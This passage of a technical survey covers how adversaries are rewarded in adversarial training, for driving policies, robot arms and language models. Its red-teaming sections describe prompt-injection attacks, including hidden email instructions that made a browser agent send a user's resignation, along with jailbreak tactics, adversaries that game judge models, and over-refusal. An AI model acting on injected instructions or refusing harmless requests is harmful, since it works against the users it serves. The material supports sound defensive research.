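Even exact regret can be a misleading reward for the adversary. Suppose a van hides a pedestrian who will step out on either its left or its right, and the car can avoid them only by choosing the correct side beforehand. The car can only guess, so its average return is −46, whereas a driver who knew the side would get 8. The regret stays at 54 however long the car trains. If every other crossing has a lower regret, the adversary will keep choosing this one.

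*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* shows this happening in mazes. Some mazes forced the agent to guess which way to turn and had a regret of 1.0. The rest were ordinary mazes with a regret of at most 0.9. The adversary almost always chose the guessing mazes, and the agent did poorly on ordinary ones. The paper's solution, ReMiDi, waits until the agent has done as well as it can on the environments with the highest regret. It then fixes the agent's behaviour there and restarts the game on environments that the agent can tell apart from them.

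In another test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Sometimes it could see which was correct, and sometimes it had to guess for ten times the reward. After ordinary regret training, it guessed even when it could see the answer, while with ReMiDi it was always right in those cases. As the paper acknowledges, these tasks were built to cause the problem. The problem hasn't been a major obstacle in most earlier benchmarks, but it may become more common as regret estimates improve, because errors in current estimates partly hide it. It should also matter more in traffic than in mazes, since drivers often can't see what they need to know. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) also warns that environments with high regret may not be efficient to learn from.

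### Realism and danger in recent driving research

Recent methods for driving usually start from recorded traffic and change the path of one road user. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the usual objective as a term that makes the adversary collide with the car, plus terms that keep the scene reasonable. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that pursuing danger alone can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism can make the adversary less effective.

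Hand-built adversary rewards often favour danger over realism. *RCG* (2025) criticises CAT and SEAL, two methods that train the car and adversary together, for putting too much weight on getting close to the car or forcing it off course, which often makes the adversary's behaviour unrealistic. The way researchers measure success can encourage this. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a hand-written adversary reward, judges its adversary by how far the other cars' total reward falls, so an adversary that causes an unavoidable crash would score well.

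Realism doesn't guarantee that the car has a way out, as Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, point out. The pedestrian who steps out 4 metres ahead might simply be looking at a phone. Training on unavoidable collisions can also make the car drive far too cautiously. They therefore let the adversary minimise the car's return $J$ only in scenes $\phi$ that some policy could handle:

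$$\min_{\phi} J(\pi, \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \phi) \ge \delta$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi'$ is any policy and $\delta$ is the lowest return that counts as safe. With $\delta = 0$, this rules out the crossing at 4 metres and selects the one at 15.

Mei and colleagues cannot check every possible policy, so they use a rule-based expert driver to help steer the scene generator towards solvable scenes. Whether a scene counts as solvable then depends on what the expert can handle, so a scene that defeats the expert but not a better driver may drop out of training. They also predict how likely the car's current policy is to succeed in each scene and choose scenes that match its ability. Together, these changes cut the training needed by up to 40.6% compared with baseline methods and reduced collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic.

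*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) also includes a rule-based expert, but as one of the drivers it uses to test scenes. Its test records the car's path through the original scene, designs an attack against that path, and reruns the scene. This makes comparisons between methods fair, but a car that reacts differently in the rerun may escape the attack.

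The designer must also decide how much of the training should be adversarial. *RiskStage* (2026) fine-tuned three driving models on mixtures containing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% adversarial scenes. In tests that checked the models' planned paths against adversarial scenes, all three had the fewest collisions after training on adversarial scenes alone. But when the models drove through a simulation, all three scored highest with 25% or 50%, so a designer who used only the first kind of test would have chosen too high a proportion.

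Training on generated scenes seems to help overall. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), training on the paper's generated scenes gave better results on unseen routes than training on scenes from five competing methods. The unseen routes came from the same eight types of traffic situation as the training routes, so this is weaker evidence about new types of situation.

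### Weights and the order of events

Each added term needs a weight, and the weights can decide which failure the adversary looks for. Suppose the adversary's reward for a collision is the sum of the logs plus $w$ times the fraction of steps on which the car broke the rules. In one collision, the pedestrian hesitates once, for a sum of −3.36, and the car breaks the rules 10% of the time. In another, the pedestrian lunges three times, for a sum of −14.55, and the car breaks the rules 40% of the time. The adversary prefers the hesitation if $w$ is below about 37 and the lunges if $w$ is above that. Designers can't derive $w$ from accident statistics or traffic law, so they usually choose it by trial and error.

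Ranking the terms avoids some of these choices. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) observe in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* that adaptive stress testing relies on constraints written into the reward by hand. Without suitable constraints the search can become trivial, for example if the car in front is free to drive backwards down a motorway. Their adversary receives no reward for a failure, however severe, unless it has kept all its own constraints, and breaking a higher-ranked constraint brings a larger penalty than breaking a lower-ranked one. Their method computes the reward from logical formulas instead of hand-written terms, but someone still has to choose the constraints and their order.

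Rules about the order of events are harder to express as a sum of terms. Suppose a pedestrian may step out only after the signal has changed. At the moment of collision, the pedestrian is on the crossing, their signal is green and the car is moving, whether they waited for the signal or stepped out a second too early. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is the same in both cases. The designer can add a variable that records whether the signal changed first and a reward term that uses it, but every further rule of this kind needs its own variable. The blame rule at the crossing already depends on order, because the car's duty depends on whether the pedestrian entered its path before or after it came too close to stop. Corso and colleagues therefore had to judge blame from the full sequence of events up to the collision.

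## Learned adversary rewards

A hand-built reward requires someone to turn a failure into a formula and choose the weights. Most people find it easier to recognise a failure than to define one. If they watched two recordings of a car approaching a pedestrian, they could probably say which was more dangerous, even if they couldn't say how much extra clearance makes up for extra speed. Learned adversary rewards use this ability by collecting judgements of examples, from people or from another model, and deriving the reward from them.

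Learning the adversary's reward from judged examples gives the reward new ways to depart from the requirement. The examples may leave out the failure that matters. The judge may make mistakes or prefer behaviour that only looks dangerous. A reward fitted to the judgements may be accurate on those examples but not on others. The adversary makes these errors worse because it searches for the highest scores, and some of those are errors in the reward.

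### Learning a goal from comparisons

Bai and colleagues, who gave the example of the robot near a bomb, built an attack method called RAT that learns its goal from comparisons. A judge compares two clips of a robot's behaviour, each 50 steps long, and picks the one closer to what the adversary should make the robot do. A neural network $\hat{r}$ assigns a reward to every step. If the clips are $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

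$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^0_t, a^0_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

For clips with total rewards of 5 and 3, this gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to minimise the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ y_0 \log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) \right]$$

Here $y_0$ is 1 and $y_1$ is 0 if the judge picked the first clip, the values swap if the judge picked the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the judge picked the first clip and 2.13 if the judge picked the second.

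The loss depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both totals by 50 and leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the overall level of the reward. The level doesn't matter if every run has the same length. But if a crash ends the run, a level that is too high rewards the adversary for postponing the crash, much as the cruise-control reward did.

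RAT doesn't train the adversary on $\hat{r}$ directly. It first trains an "intention policy", which controls the robot itself and learns to earn as much of the learned reward as possible. The adversary then falsifies the observations of a finished policy, the victim, so that the victim acts like the intention policy. If $\hat{s}$ is the false observation, the adversary minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[ h(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid \hat{s}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid s) \big) \right]$$

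where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $h(s)$ is a learned weight that gives more importance to states where the attack can achieve more.

Bai and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had learned eight tasks with doors, windows, drawers and taps. In one set of tests, the adversary had to make the arm move an object to the wrong place. In the other, it had to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks. It includes Zhang and colleagues' learned observation attacker, once with a reward fitted to comparisons and once with the true reward for the unwanted behaviour.

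| Adversary | Wrong place | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|
| Random false observations | 0% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attacker, learned reward | 13% | 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attacker, true reward | 63% | 24% |
| RAT | 85% | 91% |

The two middle rows help to separate failures caused by the learned reward from those caused by the search. In the wrong-place tests, replacing the learned reward with the true one raised the older attacker's success from 13% to 63%, so the learned reward caused many of its failures. In the opposite-task tests, the attacker still failed three times in four with the true reward, so the search was the main weakness there.

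Learning the adversary's reward is difficult partly because an adversary that can only mislead a competent victim rarely produces the unwanted behaviour at first, so the judge has few clips of it to prefer. The intention policy can produce them because it controls the arm directly. Without this policy, RAT's success fell from 99% to 22% on one drawer task and from 84% to zero on one of the tap tasks. RAT also collects data by letting the misled victim start each run and the intention policy finish it. Without this step, success on the four tasks tested was between 26% and 68%. Removing the weights $h(s)$ had much less effect, and on one task it slightly improved the attack.

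The method needs many judgements. Success on one drawer task rose from 66% with 3,000 comparisons to 97% with 9,000. At ten seconds each, 9,000 comparisons would take a person 25 hours. Bai and colleagues judged the clips with a program that always picked the one with the higher true reward. Their success rates show that comparisons can recover a reward someone has already written, but not whether people's judgements, with their mistakes and disagreements, would convey a requirement that nobody can write down.

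### Training against a preference-trained adversary

Bai and colleagues also used RAT to harden policies. One version alternates between training the protagonist and training a RAT adversary, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, but gives the adversary a different goal. Another version estimates how much of the intention policy's reward an attack could obtain and trains the protagonist to reduce that amount, without training an adversary. The table shows the protagonist's task reward, averaged over three kinds of attack.

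| Training | Lock door | Unlock door | Open tap | Close tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, negated reward | 560 | 385 | 543 | 825 |
| Alternating, stronger negated-reward attacker | 497 | 392 | 466 | 579 |
| Alternating, RAT | 668 | 615 | 466 | 947 |
| RAT's goal, no trained adversary | 607 | 559 | 1,541 | 2,052 |

Alternating with RAT gave a better average than alternating with the ordinary negated-reward attacker on three of the four tasks. But on both tap tasks, the policies trained against the negated reward scored higher under RAT's attack, by 610 to 442 and 1,362 to 1,048. Training against a particular goal therefore didn't reliably protect the arm even from an adversary with that goal. The version without a trained adversary did far better on those tasks, which suggests that the alternating training caused more of the problem than the goal did.

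The scores also vary a lot, with standard deviations above 400 in several cases. The comparison has no scores without an attack, so it can't show how much the protection reduces reward under normal conditions. More importantly, it measures task reward, which a policy could lose either by stopping halfway or by doing the opposite of its task. RAT's adversary learned to cause the second of these failures.

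### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can also write the adversary's reward as a computer program. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ARCS. The adversary controls another robot or car in the same scene as the victim. It has to cause failures through its own movements because it can't change the victim's observations or commands.

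The language model GPT-4o writes four candidate rewards from a description of the task and the available measurements. Each reward is used to train an adversary for a limited time. GPT-4o then compares the training records, including the adversaries' success rates, and picks the best candidate. In the next round, GPT-4o is given that candidate's code and record and asked for improved versions. Four rounds took 32 calls to the model.

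In a wrestling match between two simulated humanoids, the resulting reward combines a score for standing steadily with a score for fighting. The fighting score has a weight of 0.3 plus 0.7 times the adversary's win rate. An adversary that never wins therefore concentrates on staying upright, while one that wins half its matches gives fighting a weight of 0.65. The reward also includes bonuses for winning and penalties for using energy.

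ARCS then looks for critical states, in which a mistake by the victim does the most damage. A separate policy learns to pick between 20 and 40 moments at which replacing the victim's action with a random one would lower its return the most. This worked well as a way to find weak points. Random actions at the chosen moments raised the victim's failure rate by 23 to 35 percentage points across six tasks, while the same number at random moments raised it by 3 to 6. In critical states, the adversary's reward becomes

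$$R + 0.3\,(\Delta A - \Delta O)$$

where $R$ is the model-written reward, $\Delta A$ measures how far the victim's action departs from a prediction, and $\Delta O$ does the same for its observation. The intention is to reward small changes in the scene that cause large changes in the victim's behaviour. Because both terms compare a learned model's predictions with what happened, an adversary might also earn this bonus in states where the model of the victim is simply inaccurate.

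The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Task | Win or lose only | Fixed reward from earlier work | Model-written reward | With critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestling | 37 | 51 | 60 | 65 |
| Blocking a runner | 51 | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Penalty kick | 68 | 80 | 87 | 91 |
| Motorway merge | 33 | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Motorway exit | 28 | 41 | 51 | 55 |
| Motorway cut-in | 27 | 33 | 51 | 54 |

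The model-written rewards beat the better of the two older rewards by 6 to 18 points, and the critical states added another 3 to 7. The results have no error bars, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

ARCS selects rewards by how often their adversaries win, so it can select a reward with a mistaken term if the rest of the reward works. For example, one term in the published wrestling reward increases when the victim stands more upright than the adversary, although the aim was to knock the victim over. The term has a small weight, and the bonus for winning still encourages the right behavior.

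The simulator can check the outcome of a wrestling match because the match ends when someone falls or leaves the ring. The outcome is less clear-cut in the motorway-exit task, where the adversary tries to make the car miss its exit or drive unsafely, and people would require very different levels of protection against those two failures. Jiang and colleagues attacked only policies that had already been trained, so their results don't show whether training against these adversaries would make a policy safer.

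### A judge model's verdict as the reward

Rewards are especially difficult to write by hand for language models, because nobody has a formula for a harmful answer. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose actions each add a word or part of a word. In adversarial training, the adversary writes a prompt, the protagonist responds, and a third model, the judge, labels the exchange. This label is the adversary's reward. Developers call this automated red-teaming, after the practice of asking people to attack a system to find its faults.

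*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model to play both adversary and defender. The adversary rewrites plain requests. It is meant to hide the purpose of harmful requests and to make harmless ones look suspicious while keeping them harmless. Both players reason in private before they write. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, then predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

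The protagonist gains or loses one amount based on the harmfulness of its response and another based on whether it refused appropriately. The adversary gets the negative of both. With each amount set to 1 for illustration, the protagonist's rewards are as follows.

| Prompt | Response | Protagonist's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −2 |
| Harmful | Refuses | 2 |
| Harmless | Helps | 2 |
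| Harmless | Refuses | 0 |

Half of the original requests are harmless because, if all were harmful, a protagonist could earn the maximum of 2 by refusing everything. With an even split, a protagonist that refuses everything earns only 1 on average, while one that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones earns 2. The adversary also gets a bonus when the judge finds that its rewrite has stayed harmful or harmless, and both players get a bonus for following the required format.

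Liu and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of this game, a protagonist at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. In this version, the protagonist scores −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one. If some prompt produced an unsafe response, the adversary could send only that prompt, and the protagonist would score −1. The protagonist could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

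"Safe" in this proof means that the judge approves. The proof assumes that the protagonist has one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually choose their responses partly at random. An average score of 0 or more could therefore include unsafe responses offset by good ones. The extra bonuses are not zero-sum, so Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on which policies the players may use. The guarantee therefore covers only adversaries within those limits, and training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

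The practical results are more informative. The table shows them for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that had already had ordinary safety training. The first column gives the success rate of disguised harmful prompts, the second gives the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered, and the last gives the model's win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions, as scored by an automatic test.

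| Further training | Disguised attacks succeed | Harmless prompts answered | Win rate on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play gave much more protection than training on fixed attacks, but by itself it made the model worse at following ordinary instructions. Adding examples of ordinary conversations restored this ability but removed some of the protection, raising attack success from 27% to 37%. Training with the full method takes about as long as training on fixed attacks and the same conversations, roughly three and a half hours for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

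Liu and colleagues also attacked the finished models with methods that adapt to the target. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of an attack that repeatedly refines one prompt fell from 22% to 11%. An attack that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Training did not cover attacks of this kind, since each training game has one prompt and one response. The largest percentage improvements were on plain harmful requests, which the models already mostly refused. On one test, the Llama model's failure rate on these requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

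### Fooling the judge

An adversary rewarded according to a judge's verdicts can exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge labels every detailed answer about poisons as harmful. The adversary can then collect its reward by asking about first aid for poisoning, and the protagonist learns to refuse those questions. The opposite mistake, missing some type of harmful answer, is harder to notice. The adversary gets no reward for eliciting such answers, so training doesn't correct them.

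An adversary can also satisfy one part of its reward and neglect the rest. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) automatically generated rewards for attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A language model wrote a large set of specific goals and turned each into a yes-or-no question about the target model's response. For unsafe content, the success reward was the average of a judge's answer to that question and the output of a general moderation classifier.

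The adversary mostly pursued the classifier's score. In one version, the classifier counted 86% of attacks as successful, but only 3% achieved the specific goal. This can happen when the two scores are averaged, because a perfect classifier score earns half the maximum reward even if the adversary ignores the goal. Multiplying the scores would give such an attack no reward, though it might leave the adversary with very little reward to learn from at the start. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the other parts of the reward for this reason but didn't test multiplying these two scores.

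Beutel and colleagues had more success with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. No general classifier can recognise a successful injection, because the same response might be right for one user's request and wrong for another's. Success was therefore measured only by the question specific to each goal. By that measure, training raised the success rate from 2% to as much as 42%. But the same kind of question served as both reward and test, so an attack that fooled the judge would count as a success in both. They acknowledged this risk and had only anecdotal evidence that narrower questions reduce it.

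Testing with a different judge from the one used in training is a better check. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. Disguised attacks succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 49% after training with WildGuard and 86% before training. If the protagonist had only learned WildGuard's mistakes, changing the training judge should have made its WildGuard scores worse. The gains also appeared when other models judged the adaptive attacks. This is good evidence that the protection is real, although judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

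The adversary can also exploit its reward by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse. When Liu and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed protagonist, only about 60% of its rewrites kept the harmful or harmless character of the original. Its success rate stayed high, but some of those successes came from changing the request in this way, which the designers had not intended.

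### Repeating one success

Once an adversary finds a prompt that works on a fixed protagonist, it gains nothing by finding another. Beutel and colleagues measured the diversity of the attacks by comparing the text of all of them, successful or not. In the table, a diversity of 0 would mean that all the attacks were alike.

| Adversary | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 1% | 0.24 |
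| Trained on the classifier's score only | 96% | 0.02 |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attacks | 69% | 0.08 |
| Given specific goals and examples to stay close to | 89% | 0.11 |
| Also allowed several attempts, each rewarded for being new | 86% | 0.15 |

Ordinary training found an attack that almost always worked and then repeated it. Specific goals and example attacks restored some variety but lowered the success rate by 7 points. In the last row, the adversary makes a series of attacks on the same goal and receives a higher reward when each differs from earlier ones. A further version rewards differences in style and ignores differences in subject. This raised style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered the success rate to 79%.

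An adversary can also exploit rewards for variety. The adversary could make its attacks look different by adding irrelevant text, so Beutel and colleagues added a penalty for length. In the third row of the table, attacks that scored higher for variety still looked much the same to a human reader. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that rewards based on earlier attacks can encourage variety at first, but that the effect weakens as training continues.

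Self-play deals with repetition differently, because an attack stops earning reward once the protagonist learns to resist it, and the adversary has to find another. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. An adversary trained against a fixed protagonist used one tactic for 86% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. This is a clear improvement, but most of the 35 tactics were still rare or absent. The populations of adversaries described earlier address the same weakness.

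### Refusing harmless requests

A language model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing to answer anything. Latent adversarial training, in which the adversary disturbs the protagonist's internal signals instead of writing prompts, came close to this when Liu and colleagues compared it with Self-RedTeam. It nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the Llama model then answered 0.4% of harmless requests on one test, down from 92.4%. After Self-RedTeam training, the same model answered about 95%.

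Self-RedTeam guards against this by including harmless prompts and rewarding the adversary when the protagonist refuses one. This works less well when the protagonist starts with almost no safety training. Liu and colleagues tested this case on a version of Llama with its safety training removed. The success rate of disguised attacks fell from 99% to 24%, but the share of suspicious-looking harmless prompts that the model answered also fell, from 99% to 81%.

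Private reasoning may also help. After self-play without it, the ordinary Llama model answered only 53% of those harmless prompts, compared with 94% under the full method. But the full method also includes the ordinary conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. On the larger Qwen model, the difference was only 2 points.

### Hardening agents in use

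Developers now apply these methods to agents that browse the web and use people's accounts, where a prompt injection can cause harmful actions as well as bad text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Before committing to an attack, the adversary can test it in a simulator that returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, then revise it and try again. OpenAI's adversary has an advantage over outside attackers because they can't see that reasoning.

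In one of the attacks it found, hidden instructions in an email made the agent send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. An attack like this should be easier to judge than harmful text, because the agent either sent the letter or didn't. OpenAI then trained the agent on the strongest attacks, giving priority to those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI's account gives no measurement of how much this helped, and the company expects that prompt injection will probably never be completely solved.

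OpenAI later built a dedicated adversary, GPT-Red, and trained it by self-play against defending models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes how it tries a prompt, examines the response, then drops attacks that fail and develops those that work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. At least some of its attacks do more than fool a judge, since it also changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office.

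OpenAI uses the results to train its models, and GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on direct prompt injections. That is the strongest published sign that this kind of training helps a deployed system, though other changes to the model may explain part of the improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks found in earlier testing and ran its newest adversaries. New adversaries are a better test than old attacks alone, as the Go programs showed.

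Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to harden its models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it describes placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising and refusing them, but it doesn't say whether a learned adversary wrote the injections. An automated attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with added safeguards, including classifiers that scan incoming content. Anthropic found at the time that human researchers were consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks. GPT-Red's later results favour automated attackers, but GPT-Red can make far more attempts than a human team.

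The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when two extra layers of protection were active. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%, higher than the smaller Sonnet 5's 0.93%. The report doesn't attribute these results to training against a learned adversary. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and real attackers choose their attacks deliberately, not at random.

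## Replacing the adversary's reward with a formal requirement

Reward learning infers the requirement from judged examples. Engineers can instead write the requirement in a formal language and have the adversary search for runs that violate it. Wang and colleagues, whose cruise-control reward penalized lagging more than crashing, proposed training policies this way. One of their example rules forbids overtaking another car on its right except in congested traffic. Like the rule that a pedestrian must wait for the signal, it depends on the order of events, because an overtaking car is first behind the other car, then beside it, then ahead.

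### Writing a rule in temporal logic

A temporal-logic formula starts from simple statements that are true or false at each moment. For the overtaking rule, let $b$ mean that the car is behind another car, $f$ that it is ahead, and $q$ that it is alongside on the right while traffic flows freely. "Not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "if ... then" ($\rightarrow$) combine such statements, and three operators add time:

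- "Always $\varphi$", written $\mathbf{G}\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ holds at every moment from now on.
- "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\mathbf{F}\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ holds at one or more moments from now on.
- "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", written $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$, means that $\psi$ holds at some moment and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before it.

One way to write the overtaking rule is

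$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(b \wedge (b\ \mathbf{U}\ (q \wedge (q\ \mathbf{U}\ f)))\big)$$

The part in the outer brackets describes a car that is behind until it is alongside on the right, and then alongside until it is ahead. The formula requires that this never happen. A driver does not violate it if a jam forms halfway through the manoeuvre, because $q$ then stops being true before the car gets ahead. If the law is stricter, someone has to notice and change the formula.

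Wang and colleagues use metric temporal logic, which can also attach time limits to the operators. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example for a gearbox, where $g_1$ means that the car is in first gear:

$$\mathbf{G}\big( (\neg g_1 \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.1]}\, g_1) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0.1,\,1]}\, g_1 \big)$$

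If the car is out of first gear and enters it within a tenth of a second, it must be in first gear from 0.1 to 1 second after the starting moment. The formula rules out a gearbox that shifts into first and straight out again.

### Measuring how close a run comes to a violation

A true-or-false verdict gives a search little guidance, because a near miss and a perfectly safe run both count as true. The satisfaction margin replaces the verdict with a signed number. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. Most papers call this number "robustness". The table follows the rules in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020).

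| Formula | Margin at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $f(s) \ge c$ (a predicate) | $f(s_t) - c$ |
| not $\varphi$ | the margin of $\varphi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two margins |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two margins |
| always $\varphi$ | the lowest margin of $\varphi$ from $t$ onwards |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the highest margin of $\varphi$ from $t$ onwards |

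"Or" takes the larger of its parts' margins, because one true part is enough. "Always" takes the lowest margin over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule. For "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", each moment at which $\psi$ could take over is assigned the lowest of $\psi$'s margin at that moment and $\varphi$'s margins before it. The margin of the whole formula is the highest of these values.

Suppose a car follows another for four steps, with gaps of 12, 6, 1.5 and 4 metres, and must never collide with it. The formula for this requirement is "always, the gap is above zero". The margin at each step is the gap itself, and the lowest is 1.5, so the run satisfies the requirement with 1.5 metres to spare. If the third gap had been 0.5 metres, the margin would have fallen to 0.5 because the car came closer to a crash.

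The margin also implies that any run whose gap differs from this one's by less than 1.5 metres at every step avoids a collision.

The requirement in Wang and colleagues' experiments has two parts, never colliding and never driving backwards:

$$\mathbf{G}(\neg \text{collision} \wedge \neg \text{reverse})$$

Its margin is the lowest value that either part reaches during the run. (This compares a distance with a speed, so the choice of units affects the result.)

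### Falsification and the cross-entropy method

Falsification is a search for starting conditions and inputs under which a system violates a formula. If $x_0$ stands for the starting conditions, $u$ for the inputs over the run and $\rho$ for the margin, the search tries to solve

$$\min_{x_0,\, u}\ \rho(\varphi, x_0, u)$$

Any run with a result below zero is a counterexample, because the system breaks the rule in that run. The search treats the policy and simulator as a black box, so it needs no access to the policy's network, and the designer doesn't have to write a reward for the adversary. But a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove the system safe, since it may have missed a violation.

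The margin helps guide the search because it measures how close each failed attempt came to violating the requirement. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) found in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that searches guided by the margin falsified requirements more consistently than uniform random sampling did.

Wang and colleagues chose the cross-entropy method, which Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012) applied to this problem in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*. This method keeps a probability distribution over scenarios and shifts it towards those with low margins. For example, a scenario might consist of a starting gap between 10 and 50 metres and a braking strength for the leading car between 0 and 10 metres per second squared. The search draws 100 scenarios at random, simulates them all and keeps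 the ten with the lowest margins. In these ten, the gap might average 18 metres and the braking 7, with standard deviations of 4 and 1.5. The search then draws the next 100 scenarios from a normal distribution with those averages and standard deviations, and repeats the process until the distribution stops changing.

The name comes from the fitting step. In general, the search picks the parameters $\theta$ of its distribution $p_\theta$ to bring it as close as possible to a target distribution $q$ that favours low margins. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

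$$D(q, p_\theta) = \int q(\xi) \log \frac{q(\xi)}{p_\theta(\xi)}\, d\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is a scenario. Since $q$ is unknown, the search estimates the divergence from the few best samples. The best-fitting normal distribution has the same average and spread as those samples. Wang and colleagues combined normal distributions with piecewise-uniform ones.

### Training on falsified scenarios

Their training method, falsification-based robust adversarial reinforcement learning, puts this search where RARL has a second neural network:

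```
train the protagonist for 200,000 steps with no adversary
repeat:
    freeze the protagonist
    search for the leading car's start and accelerations
        that give the lowest margin
    add the scenarios found to the simulator
    unfreeze the protagonist and train it on them
```

The protagonist first trained without an adversary because it learned more slowly when disturbed too early, as Pan and colleagues had also found. The search used S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox for falsification. After every ten updates of the protagonist, S-TaLiRo produced ten scenarios, each with a starting position, a starting speed and a full sequence of accelerations for the leading car. The simulator then picked from these scenarios at random.

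The leading car always started at least a safe distance ahead. With both cars able to brake at 10 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, that distance is

$$\frac{v^2 - v_{\text{lead}}^2}{20} + 0.3\, v$$

where $v$ is the speed of the car behind. At 30 metres per second behind a car doing 20, it comes to 34 metres. This keeps the scenarios solvable and so avoids the unwinnable crossings that a collision-seeking adversary tends to find.

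Wang and colleagues trained the braking assistant and the cruise control in three ways: with no adversary, with a learned adversary that received the negated reward, and with falsification. For each method, they trained ten policies with different random seeds. The training without an adversary used leading cars from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The same data supplied 28,037 separate test scenarios. Each consists of ten seconds of real accelerations followed by the same accelerations in reverse order, so only the first half is recorded traffic. A second test drew the leading car's accelerations at random. The table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision.

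| Training | Braking, recorded traffic | Braking, random traffic | Cruise control, recorded | Cruise control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59 | 6.05 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
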